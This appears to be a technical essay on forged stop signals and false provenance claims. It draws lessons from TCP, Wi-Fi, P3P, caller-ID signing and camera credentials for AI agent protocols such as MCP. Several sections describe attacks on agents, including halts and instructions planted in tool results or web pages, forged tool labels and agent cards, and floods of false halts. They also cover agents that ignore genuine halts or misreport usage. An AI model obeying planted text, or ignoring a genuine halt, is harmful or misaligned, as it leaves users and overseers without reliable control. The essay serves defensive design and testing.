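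Comcast compared the resets to a telephone busy signal and said software would automatically try again. A blog post, *More on Comcast Blocking Peer-to-Peer Traffic* (2007), objected that some programs may not retry and that a reset already has a well-defined meaning. Comcast also said it was managing congestion, but Eckersley and colleagues triggered resets by offering a 500-kilobyte file on a line that had been idle for a day. The forgeries misled people as well as software, because users could get an error message that the other computer had closed the connection.

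The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered Comcast to stop interrupting transfers (*Commission Orders Comcast to End Discriminatory Network Management Practices*, 2008). The order found that Comcast did this regardless of the time of day or actual congestion, according to WilmerHale's *FCC Issues Long Awaited Comcast Order on Net Neutrality Violation*. An appeals court overturned the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked the authority to enforce such rules (Benton Institute's *Comcast Throttles Peer-to-Peer Traffic*). That decision concerned the FCC's powers and didn't establish that a provider may impersonate its customers.

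A customer could do little about the forgeries alone. Even if her computer recognised and discarded them, the computer at the other end would still receive forgeries and close the connection. Eckersley and colleagues thought the strongest defence was encryption that authenticates every packet, which both ends have to adopt.

Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal (2010), in *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks*, deal with an easier case, an attacker who can't see the connection and has to guess its sequence number. Under TCP's original rules, a receiver accepted any reset whose number fell within its window, the range of bytes it was ready to receive. For an attacker who already knows the addresses and ports, the average number of guesses is therefore

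$$\frac{2^{31}}{W}$$

where *W* is the size of the window in bytes. With a common window of 65,535 bytes, that is about 32,768 packets, which an attacker can easily send. The new rules are stricter:

- If the number exactly matches the next one expected, the receiver closes the connection.
- If the number is in the window but doesn't match exactly, the receiver keeps the connection open and sends a "challenge" to the other end.
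- If the number is outside the window, the receiver discards the reset.

A computer that has closed the connection answers the challenge with a second reset, which has the right number. A computer that hasn't closed it ignores the challenge, and the connection continues. The attacker now has to guess the exact number, which takes about two billion tries on average.

The stricter check can also block a genuine reset. Some firewalls delete their record of a connection as soon as the first reset arrives and then drop the challenge, so the connection stays open. Ramaiah and colleagues also recommended limiting how many challenges a computer sends. In 2016, Yue Cao and colleagues showed that Linux's version of this limit leaked enough information for an outsider to work out sequence numbers.

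Ramaiah and colleagues warn that none of this protects against an attacker on the path between the two computers. Comcast was on the path and could read the right number from the packets it carried, so the repair wouldn't have stopped it.

This old weakness also affects agents. Over the web, an MCP server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation. Ordinary web encryption protects the contents of a TCP connection but not the packets that open and close it, so a provider that forged a reset today could produce a halt that the marketplace's server has to accept. QUIC authenticates its closing messages, which makes such forgery much harder. A server on TCP could cancel only when it receives an encrypted close message and treat a sudden break as a fault, but MCP's rule doesn't seem to make that distinction.

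### Source quench

Source quench was a message used to ask a computer to send data more slowly. The internet's 1989 rules for hosts required a computer that received one to slow down. The message travelled separately from the connection it referred to, and an outsider could forge it to slow other people's traffic without seeing that traffic.

*Deprecation of ICMP Source Quench Messages* (Gont, 2012) reversed the rule, so TCP MUST now silently discard every source quench message. Firewalls must discard them too and should log each one as a security fault. Most developers were already ignoring the old rule while it was still mandatory. Linux had ignored the messages since 2004, and several other operating systems had since 2005. They were right to do so, because obeying the rule exposed their users to attack and brought them almost no benefit.

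Forgery was one reason for abolishing source quench, but probably not the main one. The message was a poor remedy for congestion and treated connections unfairly, and in 1995 the IETF had said that routers should stop sending it. By 2012 there were hardly any genuine messages left to lose. Abolishing halts for agents would do much more harm, because people have good reasons to send them.

The replacement, Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), marks packets already in transit. The receiver sees the mark and tells the sender, within the same connection, to slow down. To forge this signal, an outsider must get a false packet accepted as part of the connection, which is harder than sending a separate message. A halt that refers to an existing session gains some of the same protection.

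### Wi-Fi disconnections and airtime reservations

A laptop or an access point can end a Wi-Fi connection by sending a disconnect message. The original standard didn't authenticate these messages, so anyone within radio range could forge one. Bellardo and Savage (2003), in *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks*, tested the attack and proposed a repair that needed no cryptography. With this repair, the access point waits 5 to 10 seconds before acting on a disconnect message. If the laptop sends more data in that time, the access point ignores the message, because a laptop that had really left would have stopped sending.

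The marketplace's agent could also check a halt against the messages that follow it. If the buyer's agent appears to halt the purchase and then answers a question about the delivery address, one of the two messages is probably false. But waiting for another message is dangerous if the halt is genuine and the marketplace's agent is about to pay. The marketplace's agent should therefore pause at once, which is easy to undo, and wait a few seconds before canceling the order.

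Wi-Fi messages also include a field for how long the sender will need the channel, and other devices stay silent for that long. An attacker can repeatedly reserve airtime without using it. In Bellardo and Savage's simulations, this starved the other devices of airtime, but it failed on the hardware they tried because the hardware didn't implement the reservation rule properly. They proposed capping the length of reservation that a device will honor.

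The industry later added management frame protection, which lets a device check cryptographically that a disconnect message comes from the network it joined. It doesn't cover airtime reservations. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2022), in *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures*, could still disconnect any client from home and company networks that used the protection, and they proposed further changes to the standard. That a very simple halt message was still not secure nearly two decades after the first paper suggests that more complicated halts between companies may also be hard to secure.

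### False quota reports

An attacker can forge a message to make another party do less. A self-interested endpoint can also send false reports to get more for itself.

A TCP sender uses the receiver's acknowledgments to decide how fast it may send. Stefan Savage and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that a receiver could speed up its own download by, for instance, acknowledging data that hadn't arrived yet. An honest sender would then send faster, leaving less bandwidth for everyone else on the link. Some tricks were easy to fix. A receiver could split one acknowledgment into many, but this gains nothing if the sender counts the bytes acknowledged instead of the messages. Premature acknowledgments are harder to catch because the sender can't see what has arrived. The researchers proposed putting a nonce in each packet, a random value that the receiver has to report back and doesn't know until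 the packet arrives.

The ECN nonce, which the IETF published as an experiment in 2003, was designed to catch receivers that hide congestion marks. The sender put a random bit in each packet, and a router that marked the packet erased the bit. To hide a mark, the receiver had to guess the missing bit, with a 50 percent chance of being wrong. A receiver that hid ten marks had a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection.

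This was a clever, low-overhead check on dishonesty, but almost nobody used it, probably because it required new software at both ends to catch a kind of cheating that seldom caused visible trouble. The IETF retired it in 2018 and freed its place in the packet header for other experiments.

Agents' quota reports could use the same principle, that a report should contain something the reporter couldn't know or produce without telling the truth. When the marketplace's agent reports that it has spent 150 of the buyer's 200 euros, her agent should ask for the bank's record of the charge. Computing time and model calls are harder to check, because the company that reports the usage often owns the machines and sends the bill.

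A false quota can also starve an honest client. In the security section of their draft on rate-limit headers, Polli and colleagues warn that a very long waiting time can keep a client away. The buyer's agent might receive this line:

```
RateLimit: "daily";r=0;t=1000000
```

The agent would act as if it had no requests left for the next eleven and a half days. Encryption keeps outsiders from inserting such a line, but the server itself can still insert one, as can a gateway or content network that decrypts traffic for it.

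Polli and colleagues advise clients to decide in advance which values they consider reasonable. A client might cap its own request rate whatever allowance it sees, and retry anyway if the stated wait exceeds ten minutes. A false value can then do no more damage than the client's own limits allow. The client will sometimes override a genuine limit, but that does little harm because the server can reject the request. Ignoring a suspicious halt is riskier than ignoring a suspicious quota, because a marketplace can't reverse a mistaken purchase as easily.

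### Halts in tool results

A language model reads tool results as text, and a halt in that text looks like any other instruction that somebody may have planted there. Munirathinam concedes that a malicious server could send a Recuse signal to manipulate an agent. The signal's listed parameters include a reason, a scope, an ID and an expiry time, but not a signature.

A forged halt can also come from a server that isn't malicious. A tool that fetches web pages returns whatever strangers have written on them, so a rival seller could put a halt in a bicycle's description and stop any agent that fetched it. The interceptor makes this easier because it ends the run without calling the model.

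A model trained to resist planted instructions will also distrust genuine halts. Better training can't fully solve this, because a forged halt can be identical to a genuine one. Claude Code defers to a server's own notice, which is sensible if the server's operator wrote it but would also help a forger.

The harness should therefore receive halts outside the text that the model reads, check them with ordinary code, and then stop the agent. To do this, it has to know who is on the other end of each connection. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require clients to verify which provider a tool belongs to, so a client connected to several servers may run the wrong provider's tool. A client that confuses providers could also attribute a halt to the wrong one. The paper finds even weaker safeguards in Agora,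 a protocol whose agents negotiate their own message formats and whose design assumes that everybody cooperates.

### What a genuine halt has to prove

A receiver must check who sent the halt, whether that sender may stop this task, whether the halt is current, and how much it covers. A signature helps with every check except the sender's authority, but it isn't enough to complete any of them by itself.

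| What the halt must prove | Attack if the proof is missing | What a signature adds | What the receiver also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A stranger halts the purchase in the buyer's name | Shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the halt | A reliable record of whose key it is |
| Authority over this task | Another customer halts her order, using his own valid key | Nothing | A record of who may halt the order |
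| Freshness | Somebody resends a genuine halt from an earlier occasion | Prevents changes to the date or serial number | An accurate clock, and a memory of past halts |
| Scope | Somebody turns a halt of the delivery into a halt of the whole purchase | Prevents changes to the stated scope | A rule on how much this sender may halt |

Howlett's signed stop command also has timestamp and expiry fields, but his sample leaves the expiry field empty and has no serial number. Unless the receiver keeps a record of past commands, someone could resend an old suspension after the agent has resumed work.

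For a purchase, there is a simpler way to prove authority than Howlett's hierarchy. The buyer's agent can choose a long random secret for each task and include its hash in the order. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. To halt the task, her agent reveals the secret. In the invented notation of the first message, the order and the halt might include:

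```json
{"taskId": "bike-7", "haltHash": "9c41..."}

{"taskId": "bike-7", "haltSecret": "e7d0..."}
```

The marketplace hashes the secret and compares the result with the order. It needs neither a directory of keys nor the buyer's identity. The secret works for only one task, so resending it has no further effect. The secret is similar to the exact sequence number that TCP now requires in a reset, except that nobody along the path can read the secret before the buyer uses it.

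If the marketplace passes the hash on to the courier, the buyer can halt the delivery herself, which she couldn't do under MCP's rule that clients may cancel only their own requests. She would need a second secret to halt only the delivery, because anyone who sees the first can stop everything tied to it. A dishonest marketplace could also give the courier a different hash.

With these proofs, the marketplace can no longer claim that it mistook her halt for a forgery, though none of them forces it to stop.

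### When to obey an unverified halt

Many halts will presumably arrive without such proof for years to come. Let *p* be the chance that a halt is genuine, *D* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm that obeying a genuine halt prevents. If the agent obeys, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*, because it may have stopped for nothing. If it carries on, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. Obeying is better when

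$$pH > (1-p)D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If a needless stop costs 50 euros and a genuine halt prevents 1,000 euros of harm, the agent should stop when the probability that the halt is genuine exceeds 50/1,050, or 4.8 percent. If the two amounts are swapped, the threshold rises to 95.2 percent. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may well face the higher threshold.

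An agent can lower the threshold by pausing before it cancels. If a one-minute pause costs 1 euro and prevents the harm while the agent asks the buyer to confirm, pausing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1 percent.

The rule works only if the receiver counts other people's losses. The marketplace loses a 15-euro commission when it stops. If nobody penalises it for ignoring a genuine halt, its own *H* is zero and its threshold is 100 percent, so it never has a selfish reason to obey an unverified halt. It can also justify carrying on by saying that the halt might be forged.

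An attacker can defeat the rule even when the receiver is honest. Suppose *n* false halts arrive for every genuine one, and the receiver can't tell them apart. Then *p* is 1/(1 + *n*), and obeying is worthwhile only if *n* is less than *H*/*D*, which is 20 with the first set of values.

| False halts per genuine halt | Chance that a halt is genuine | Best response | Loss per genuine halt (euros) | Remaining value of accepting halts (euros) |
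|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Obey | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 16.7% | Obey | 250 | 750 |
| 15 | 6.3% | Obey | 750 | 250 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Either | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | Ignore | 1,000 | 0 |

An attacker who sends fewer than 20 false halts does damage through needless stops. If the attacker sends more, the receiver's best response is to ignore every halt, which in effect disables the function. An attacker who wants a harmful task to continue could send false halts for a week and begin the task once operators had started ignoring them. The receiver would then lose the full 1,000 euros despite following the formula correctly.

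Checking each halt makes flooding harder. If pausing and asking for confirmation costs 1 euro, checking is worthwhile until there are about 1,000 false halts for every genuine one. Checking a signature or a hash costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so an attacker would have to overwhelm the computer that does the checking. The receiver could limit how many halts it checks per minute, but if all senders shared one limit, an attacker could use it up and keep the buyer's halt from being checked. Separate limits for each task or customer would be safer.

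### How to test authenticated halts between organisations

A company that runs all its own agents can issue the keys and record who may stop which task. It is much less clear whether this works between a buyer, a marketplace and a courier that have no common authority.

A good test would place small, unannounced orders, like the test of ordinary halts, but through a chain of agents that at least three companies had built independently. The testers would mix genuine halts with forgeries: halts without a valid proof, halts from the wrong customer, old halts, and halts that exceed the sender's authority. They would also replace keys mid-task, break connections and let clocks drift, because these can make a receiver reject a genuine halt. They would need both the courier's and the bank's records to see whether all the work had stopped.

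Let *r* be the share of genuine halts that fail and *a* the share of false halts that succeed. Accepting authenticated halts is better than ignoring all halts if

$$r + \frac{n\,a\,D}{H} < 1$$

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 false halts for every genuine one, with *D* and *H* still at 50 and 1,000 euros. If 5 percent of genuine halts fail and 0.1 percent of false ones succeed, the left side is 0.10, and the halt function keeps 90 percent of its value. If 2 percent of false halts succeed, the function does more harm than good, so rejecting 98 percent of forgeries is not enough here.

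The testers would need about 3,000 false halts of each kind, with no successes, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent succeed. They should report each kind separately, since a marketplace might reject every bad signature and still accept a halt from the wrong customer. If the chain passed, a buyer could rely on authenticated halts with companies like those in the test, at least until their software changed. If the marketplace stopped but the courier didn't, the testers could next try a secret that lets the buyer halt the courier directly. If many genuine halts failed because of lost keys or wrong clocks, the buyer would do better to have her bank block the payment.

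## Forged provenance and false self-description

A forged halt makes a receiver stop when it should carry on. A false permitting field makes it trust too much. If the marketplace's agent believes a false approval, it charges the buyer for a bicycle she never chose. If her own client believes a false "read-only" label, it places the order without asking her. Claims about origin and capability can mislead a receiver in four ways:

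- *Fabrication.* Somebody makes up a claim, such as an approval from a buyer who gave none.
- *Removal.* Somebody deletes a true claim, such as a note that the bicycle's photograph came from an image generator.
- *False signing.* The right party signs a claim that isn't true, as when the marketplace signs a card listing a refund function it never built.
- *Copying.* Somebody moves a true claim to a place where it is false, for instance by attaching the buyer's approval of one bicycle to another.

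A signature prevents most fabrication because the forger doesn't have the key. It can't stop a signer from lying or being wrong, and anyone who deletes a claim can usually delete its signature too.

### P3P's privacy codes

The best-measured case of false self-description involves the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web privacy standard published in 2002. P3P let a website summarise in short codes what it did with its cookies, the small files that a site uses to recognise a returning browser. The code `NID`, for example, meant that the site kept nothing that could identify the visitor. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a summary or with one listing certain practices. The browser therefore relaxed its blocking when a summary was favourable, although it couldn't tell whether the summary was true.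 Under the standard, sites "MUST make these statements in good faith".

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (*Token Attempt*, 2010) collected summaries from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34 percent. They looked only for faults that a program can detect, namely codes that don't exist, required codes that are missing, and codes that contradict each other. Internet Explorer checked for none of these. It searched for combinations of codes it was set to reject and ignored any code it didn't recognise, so about 98 percent of the faulty summaries got their cookies through. Amazon's summary consisted of the single code `AMZN`, which means nothing in P3P, and Facebook's was `HONK` in 2009.

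The researchers distinguish error from deceit. Some administrators had swapped letters, writing `TIA` for `TAI`, or used a code from an early draft of the standard. Another clue is whether a site had published the full privacy file that P3P required. Of the sites with error-free summaries, 27 percent had done so, compared with 10 percent of those with errors. But the figure was 40 percent for sites whose codes were inconsistent about making decisions on individual visitors, so those inconsistencies look more like honest misunderstandings of the codes.

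Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the browser's filter and didn't consider whether their codes were accurate. Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid summary as a fix for blocked cookies, and the researchers found that summary 2,756 times.

A stricter browser would have caught `AMZN`, but not a summary that a blog post on O'Reilly's site recommended for getting cookies past any privacy setting. That summary appeared 4,360 times and contained no detectable error. The researchers looked up the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. Fifteen had no policy they could find, and the other 15 had policies that didn't match the codes. If every copy was false, the share of bad summaries rises from 34 to 47 percent. The researchers expected errors to fall if the browser checked for them, but said less detectable ones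 might become more common. That seems likely, because site operators can find a ready-made summary with a web search.

MCP's tool annotations could become unreliable in the same way. Yao and colleagues estimate that cautious defaults would close most gaps in approval, but they apparently assume that developers would keep labeling tools as they do today. If a missing label triggered a dialog on every call, a tool's developer would have much the same reason to write "read-only" that Amazon had to write `AMZN`.

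### Signed calls from spoofed numbers

P3P codes had no signatures, but signatures wouldn't have helped much, since nobody doubted which site had sent the codes. American phone companies sign a more contested claim, that a caller has a right to use the number shown on the recipient's screen. Under the STIR/SHAKEN framework, the company that puts a call onto an internet-based phone network attaches a signed token containing its own name, the caller's number and one of three grades. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed in May, describes the grades as follows.

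| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with a call from abroad, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

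A company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities to sign calls, so a stranger can't easily fabricate a grade. But the industry's technical standard lets each company decide how a customer must prove its right to a number, and some require very little proof. Lingo Telecom relied on a general assurance from its customer when it gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that came from a spoofed number and played a deepfake of President Biden's voice.

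An A is still somewhat informative. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 1.6 percent of A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 3.8 percent of B-grade calls and 7.8 percent of C-grade calls. The data come from calls to customers of a company that sells call-authentication software. However, some signers are much worse than average. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in the traffic they signed, 71 percent of signed calls had an A.

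The FCC also cites Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, which reports that 48 percent of illegal calls have an A. Some of those grades may be correct, because an A covers the caller's right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. A swindler who rents his number legitimately qualifies for one. An A on a call from an invalid number is better evidence of false signing, because no customer can have a right to use such a number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers did so for 57 percent.

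The FCC calls a lack of specific rules the primary cause of improper grades, but in the next paragraph it calls bad actors the main driver. Its proposals address both. They would specify what counts as proof of a right to a number, which would exclude a general assurance like the one Lingo accepted. They would also prohibit companies from knowingly giving a wrong grade or selling a better one. The FCC also wants to recognise certificates from the company that assigned a number, which a smaller phone company could show to whichever company puts its customers' calls onto the network.

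A missing signature is a poor reason to suspect a caller, because nearly half of all calls arrive unsigned. TransNexus found signatures on 54.8 percent of calls on arrival, the highest share it has recorded. Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, so calls that cross them lose it, and the FCC is concerned that some companies choose those routes on purpose. The rate is much higher among the largest American carriers, which signed and verified 85 percent of the traffic between them in 2025, according to TNS.

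### Nikon's signed picture of a flying pug

A signer can also vouch for something false even when everyone involved is honest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, signed records of where a photograph or other file came from. In August 2025, Nikon added them to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need their work to be highly trusted.

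Within about a week, a user named Adam Horshack got the camera to sign pictures it hadn't taken. Its multiple-exposure mode merges several shots into one image, and the camera signed the result even when one of the shots had no credentials, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's file format and ran it through the same mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed an exact digital copy of this image and that the signature passed validation.

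The camera protected its key but used it to sign whatever reached the signing software, so Horshack didn't need to steal the key or break any cryptography. Agents could have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues want an agent to sign a log of its actions with a key that the operating system's kernel protects. That prevents a thief from signing entries elsewhere, but if planted text persuades the agent to record an approval that the buyer never gave, the agent could sign that with the protected key too.

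Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. This also affects photographers who used the feature honestly. Revocation works only if the program checking a picture looks up whether the certificate is still valid. heise online's *Photo news* pointed out that other verification sites kept accepting the falsified images, so Nikon couldn't solve the problem alone.

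Content credentials are much easier to remove than to forge, since a screenshot is enough to remove them. Online platforms also commonly strip them from uploads. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act prohibits large platforms from knowingly doing this, as far as is technically feasible. The rule should help honest photographers, but it would also preserve forged credentials.

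### Agent cards, tool labels and delegation chains

All four failures can occur in the bicycle purchase.

| | Fabrication | Removal | False signing | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | A stranger publishes a card in the marketplace's name | A directory deletes the line that requires a login | The marketplace signs a card listing refunds that its agent can't make | A thief serves the marketplace's genuine card from his own address |
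| Tool label | A gateway adds "read-only" to somebody else's tool | A gateway drops the label "destructive" | A developer signs a "read-only" label for a tool that places orders | A client applies one server's label to another server's tool of the same name |
| Delegation chain | The marketplace invents the buyer's approval | The marketplace leaves out a condition of her approval | Her own agent signs an approval that its language model hallucinated | The marketplace attaches her approval of one bicycle to another |

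Only a client that requires A2A's optional card signature would detect the stranger's card and the directory's deletion. If the client accepts unsigned cards, the directory can delete the signature along with the login requirement.

Removing a tool label does little harm if the client follows MCP's cautious defaults, but a delegation chain has no such default. Suppose a buyer approves a purchase only if the seller accepts returns. If the marketplace's agent drops that condition, the courier's agent sees an unconditional approval. The buyer's agent should therefore sign the approval and its conditions together, so that removing any part invalidates the signature.

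A claim has to specify the context in which it holds, or someone can copy it into another. The token on a phone call includes the number called and the time, which makes it nearly useless for any other call. In Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE design, each skill credential contains the identifier of the agent it belongs to, so a different agent can't present it. The buyer's approval should likewise include the order, the price and an expiry time. Tool labels are harder to bind to a context, because a client has to know which server it is dealing with, and Anbiaee and colleagues found that MCP doesn't require clients to check this.

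A claim can also become false when the code it describes changes. Suppose somebody tests the marketplace's refund function in March and the developers rewrite it in April. An issuer could tie the credential to a fingerprint of the tested code, so that any change to the code invalidates the credential. But the buyer's agent can't see which code is running on the marketplace's computers, so it would have to trust the marketplace or special hardware to report the fingerprint.

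False signing is the hardest of the four to prevent. Zou and colleagues write that under InterSAGE "an agent cannot advertise skills it does not hold". That claim is too strong, because a credential shows only that an issuer vouched for the skill, and the issuer may have been careless, mistaken or bribed. They also mention ClawHavoc, a supply-chain attack involving more than 824 malicious agent skills. A distributor that didn't notice the skills were malicious could have signed a valid credential for each one.

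### What attestation, liability and testing add

Independent attestation helps only if the attester has examined the particular claim. Leon and colleagues found 391 websites that sent P3P codes and held a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. The codes of 134 of them (34 percent) had errors, the same rate as for all the sites in the study. TRUSTe apparently didn't review the codes before it awarded a seal. Similarly, a "verified" mark on the marketplace's agent card could mean that somebody tested its refunds, or only that the company exists.

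The best attester is usually whoever already has the relevant record. The FCC's idea about numbers is appealing because the company that assigned a number knows who holds it. In the bicycle example, the buyer's bank knows whether a refund has arrived, and the courier knows whether it has collected a parcel. The marketplace knows both only secondhand, and it has a commission at stake.

Liability gives signers a reason to check what they sign, and a signature makes it easier to hold them liable. The tokens on the fake Biden calls identified Lingo as the company that had vouched for the number. Even without signatures, a machine-readable claim can count as a promise. In 2002, someone proposed that websites send a favourable P3P summary plus an extra code that in effect disavowed it. Cranor (2002) replied on a P3P mailing list that unknown codes don't change a summary's meaning, so the site would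 still be making a statement about its practices. She noted that many people thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would consider the trick deceptive.

Regulators from several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding. But by 2010 the FTC had taken no action over a false machine-readable policy, and a third of the summaries had errors. The unenforced liability seems to have had little effect. State attorneys general now want the FCC to set base penalties for companies that violate STIR/SHAKEN, according to WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Push For Stronger Robocall Protections*.

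Instead of trusting the signer of a "read-only" label, a researcher can test it by running the tool on a copy of a database and comparing the contents before and after. A change proves the label false, but an unchanged database is weaker evidence that the label is true, because the tool may behave differently with other inputs or after the next update.

Nobody can test every tool continuously, but random tests with penalties can make lying unprofitable. If testers check 2 percent of labels each year and each false one they find costs its signer 1,000 euros, the expected penalty for a false label is 20 euros a year. A marketplace that earns two extra commissions from a false label would still profit, so tools that handle money would need a higher penalty or testing rate.

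### How to tell whether provenance helps when some signers lie

A permitting field is useful when it lets the receiver skip a check that it didn't need. Let *c* be the cost of asking the buyer to confirm an action, *L* the loss if an unsafe action goes ahead, and *q* the share of actions with a valid "safe" label that are in fact unsafe. If the buyer would have caught every unsafe action, skipping the confirmation is worthwhile when

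$$qL < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a confirmation takes time she values at 10 cents, and a wrong purchase costs 150 euros. The client should skip the confirmation only if fewer than one label in 1,500 is false. If the worst outcome is a useless web search that costs 20 cents, the client can skip it even if nearly half the labels are false. Labels that were wrong as often as P3P's summaries would be reliable enough for the search but not for the purchase. Dishonest signers will also concentrate on purchases, where a false label earns them the most, so an average error rate across all tools would be misleading.

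A trial could compare three clients on the same mix of small purchases and harmless tasks. The first would ignore all labels and always ask the user for confirmation, the second would accept any label with a valid signature, and the third would accept only labels from signers with a good record or claims that had been independently tested. The researchers would pay some operators to lie, strip some true claims and copy others to the wrong place. For each client, they would then add up the losses shown in bank statements and database contents, and the time spent on confirmations. After the first round, they would tell the lying operators how each client decides and run the trial again.

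If the selective client still has the lowest total cost in the second round, provenance fields improve decisions even when some signers lie and know the defenses they face. If it has the lowest cost only in the first round, its advantage depends on attackers not having noticed the labels yet. If the client that always asks has the lowest cost in both rounds, the buyer should keep the confirmation dialog and use signed claims only to find out afterwards who lied to her. For purchases, the researchers would need about 4,500 accepted labels with no false ones to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-label rate is below one in 1,500.

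## How far enforcement by infrastructure reaches

Infrastructure such as the buyer's card limit looks like the answer when agents ignore signals or lie, but it works only under four conditions:

- *Passage.* The harmful action has to go through the enforcement point.
- *Recognition.* The enforcement point has to distinguish the action from ordinary use.
- *Motive.* Whoever runs the enforcement point needs a reason to act.
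- *Authority.* Somebody needs the right to order the stop.

Suppose the buyer has cancelled the bicycle and the marketplace's agent carries on. Three companies might be able to stop it.

| | Her bank | The company hosting the marketplace's agent | The company supplying its language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Sees the charge, unless the marketplace can bill her another way | Carries everything the agent does | Sees only the agent's requests for its next step |
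| Recognition | Can spot a charge above the limit, but not a charge for a cancelled order | Can't tell a cancelled order from any other | Could read the halt, if the marketplace's program passes it on |
| Motive | She is its customer | The marketplace is its customer | The marketplace is its customer |
| Authority | She can block the card | The marketplace or a court can order a stop | The marketplace or a court can, and so can the supplier under its own terms |

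Even the bank needs the buyer to tell it about the halt. The shortfalls also multiply, so if each condition holds in 80 percent of the cases where the previous ones hold, infrastructure stops only 41 percent of the harm. A court order can make up for a missing motive, since a hosting company that doesn't want to cut off a customer will usually obey it, but an order can't help if the action takes another route.

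Perez argues that AI agents tend to split these conditions among different parties. The party with the legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means, the party that sees the danger first may have neither, and the party that profits may not want to stop it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in telecommunications, where one agent may depend on separate vendors for its model, hosting, software framework and tools. They think a network operator will struggle to hold all of these vendors to account, by contract or by technical means.

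### How often anything stopped a harmful AI system

Perez also studied reported incidents, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop a set of coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213.

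Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent. A stop counts only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. Perez counts this as an incident without a stop, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
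| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Platforms and cloud providers, the category closest to an outside enforcement point, ended 34 incidents, less than 3 percent of the total. This percentage doesn't measure how often infrastructure enforcement succeeds, because the database lists things that went wrong and successes mostly go unrecorded, as with robots.txt. When a bank declines a bad charge, for example, there is usually nothing to report.

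In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. Perez asked whether people in those 632 cases lacked the legal authority to use existing means or needed technology that nobody had built yet.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
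|---|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that isn't an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Of the 30 agents in the "technology missing" column, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents, so the last row gives limited support to the idea that software agents mainly need better technology. A car's failure to recognise a lorry in time is little evidence of whether a bank can block a payment. The study has a handful of cases like the bicycle purchase, and Perez did not register this breakdown in advance.

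### Two language models as coders

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of the incidents, but much of that agreement could be luck, because "nothing" was the usual answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies a chance rate of about 63 percent. The models' agreement was therefore 17 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 37. They agreed in 60 percent of the incidents on whether a stop would have been feasible, with a kappa of only 0.32.

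Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two language models can misread a news report in the same way. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He deliberately chose harder cases, so the true error rate is probably lower than one in five, but nobody knows by how much. News reports also leave things out, which would be a problem for a human coder too.

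The 80 percent figure is fairly robust to these problems. Where the models disagreed, Perez's rules favoured finding a stop. Resolving those disagreements the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent.

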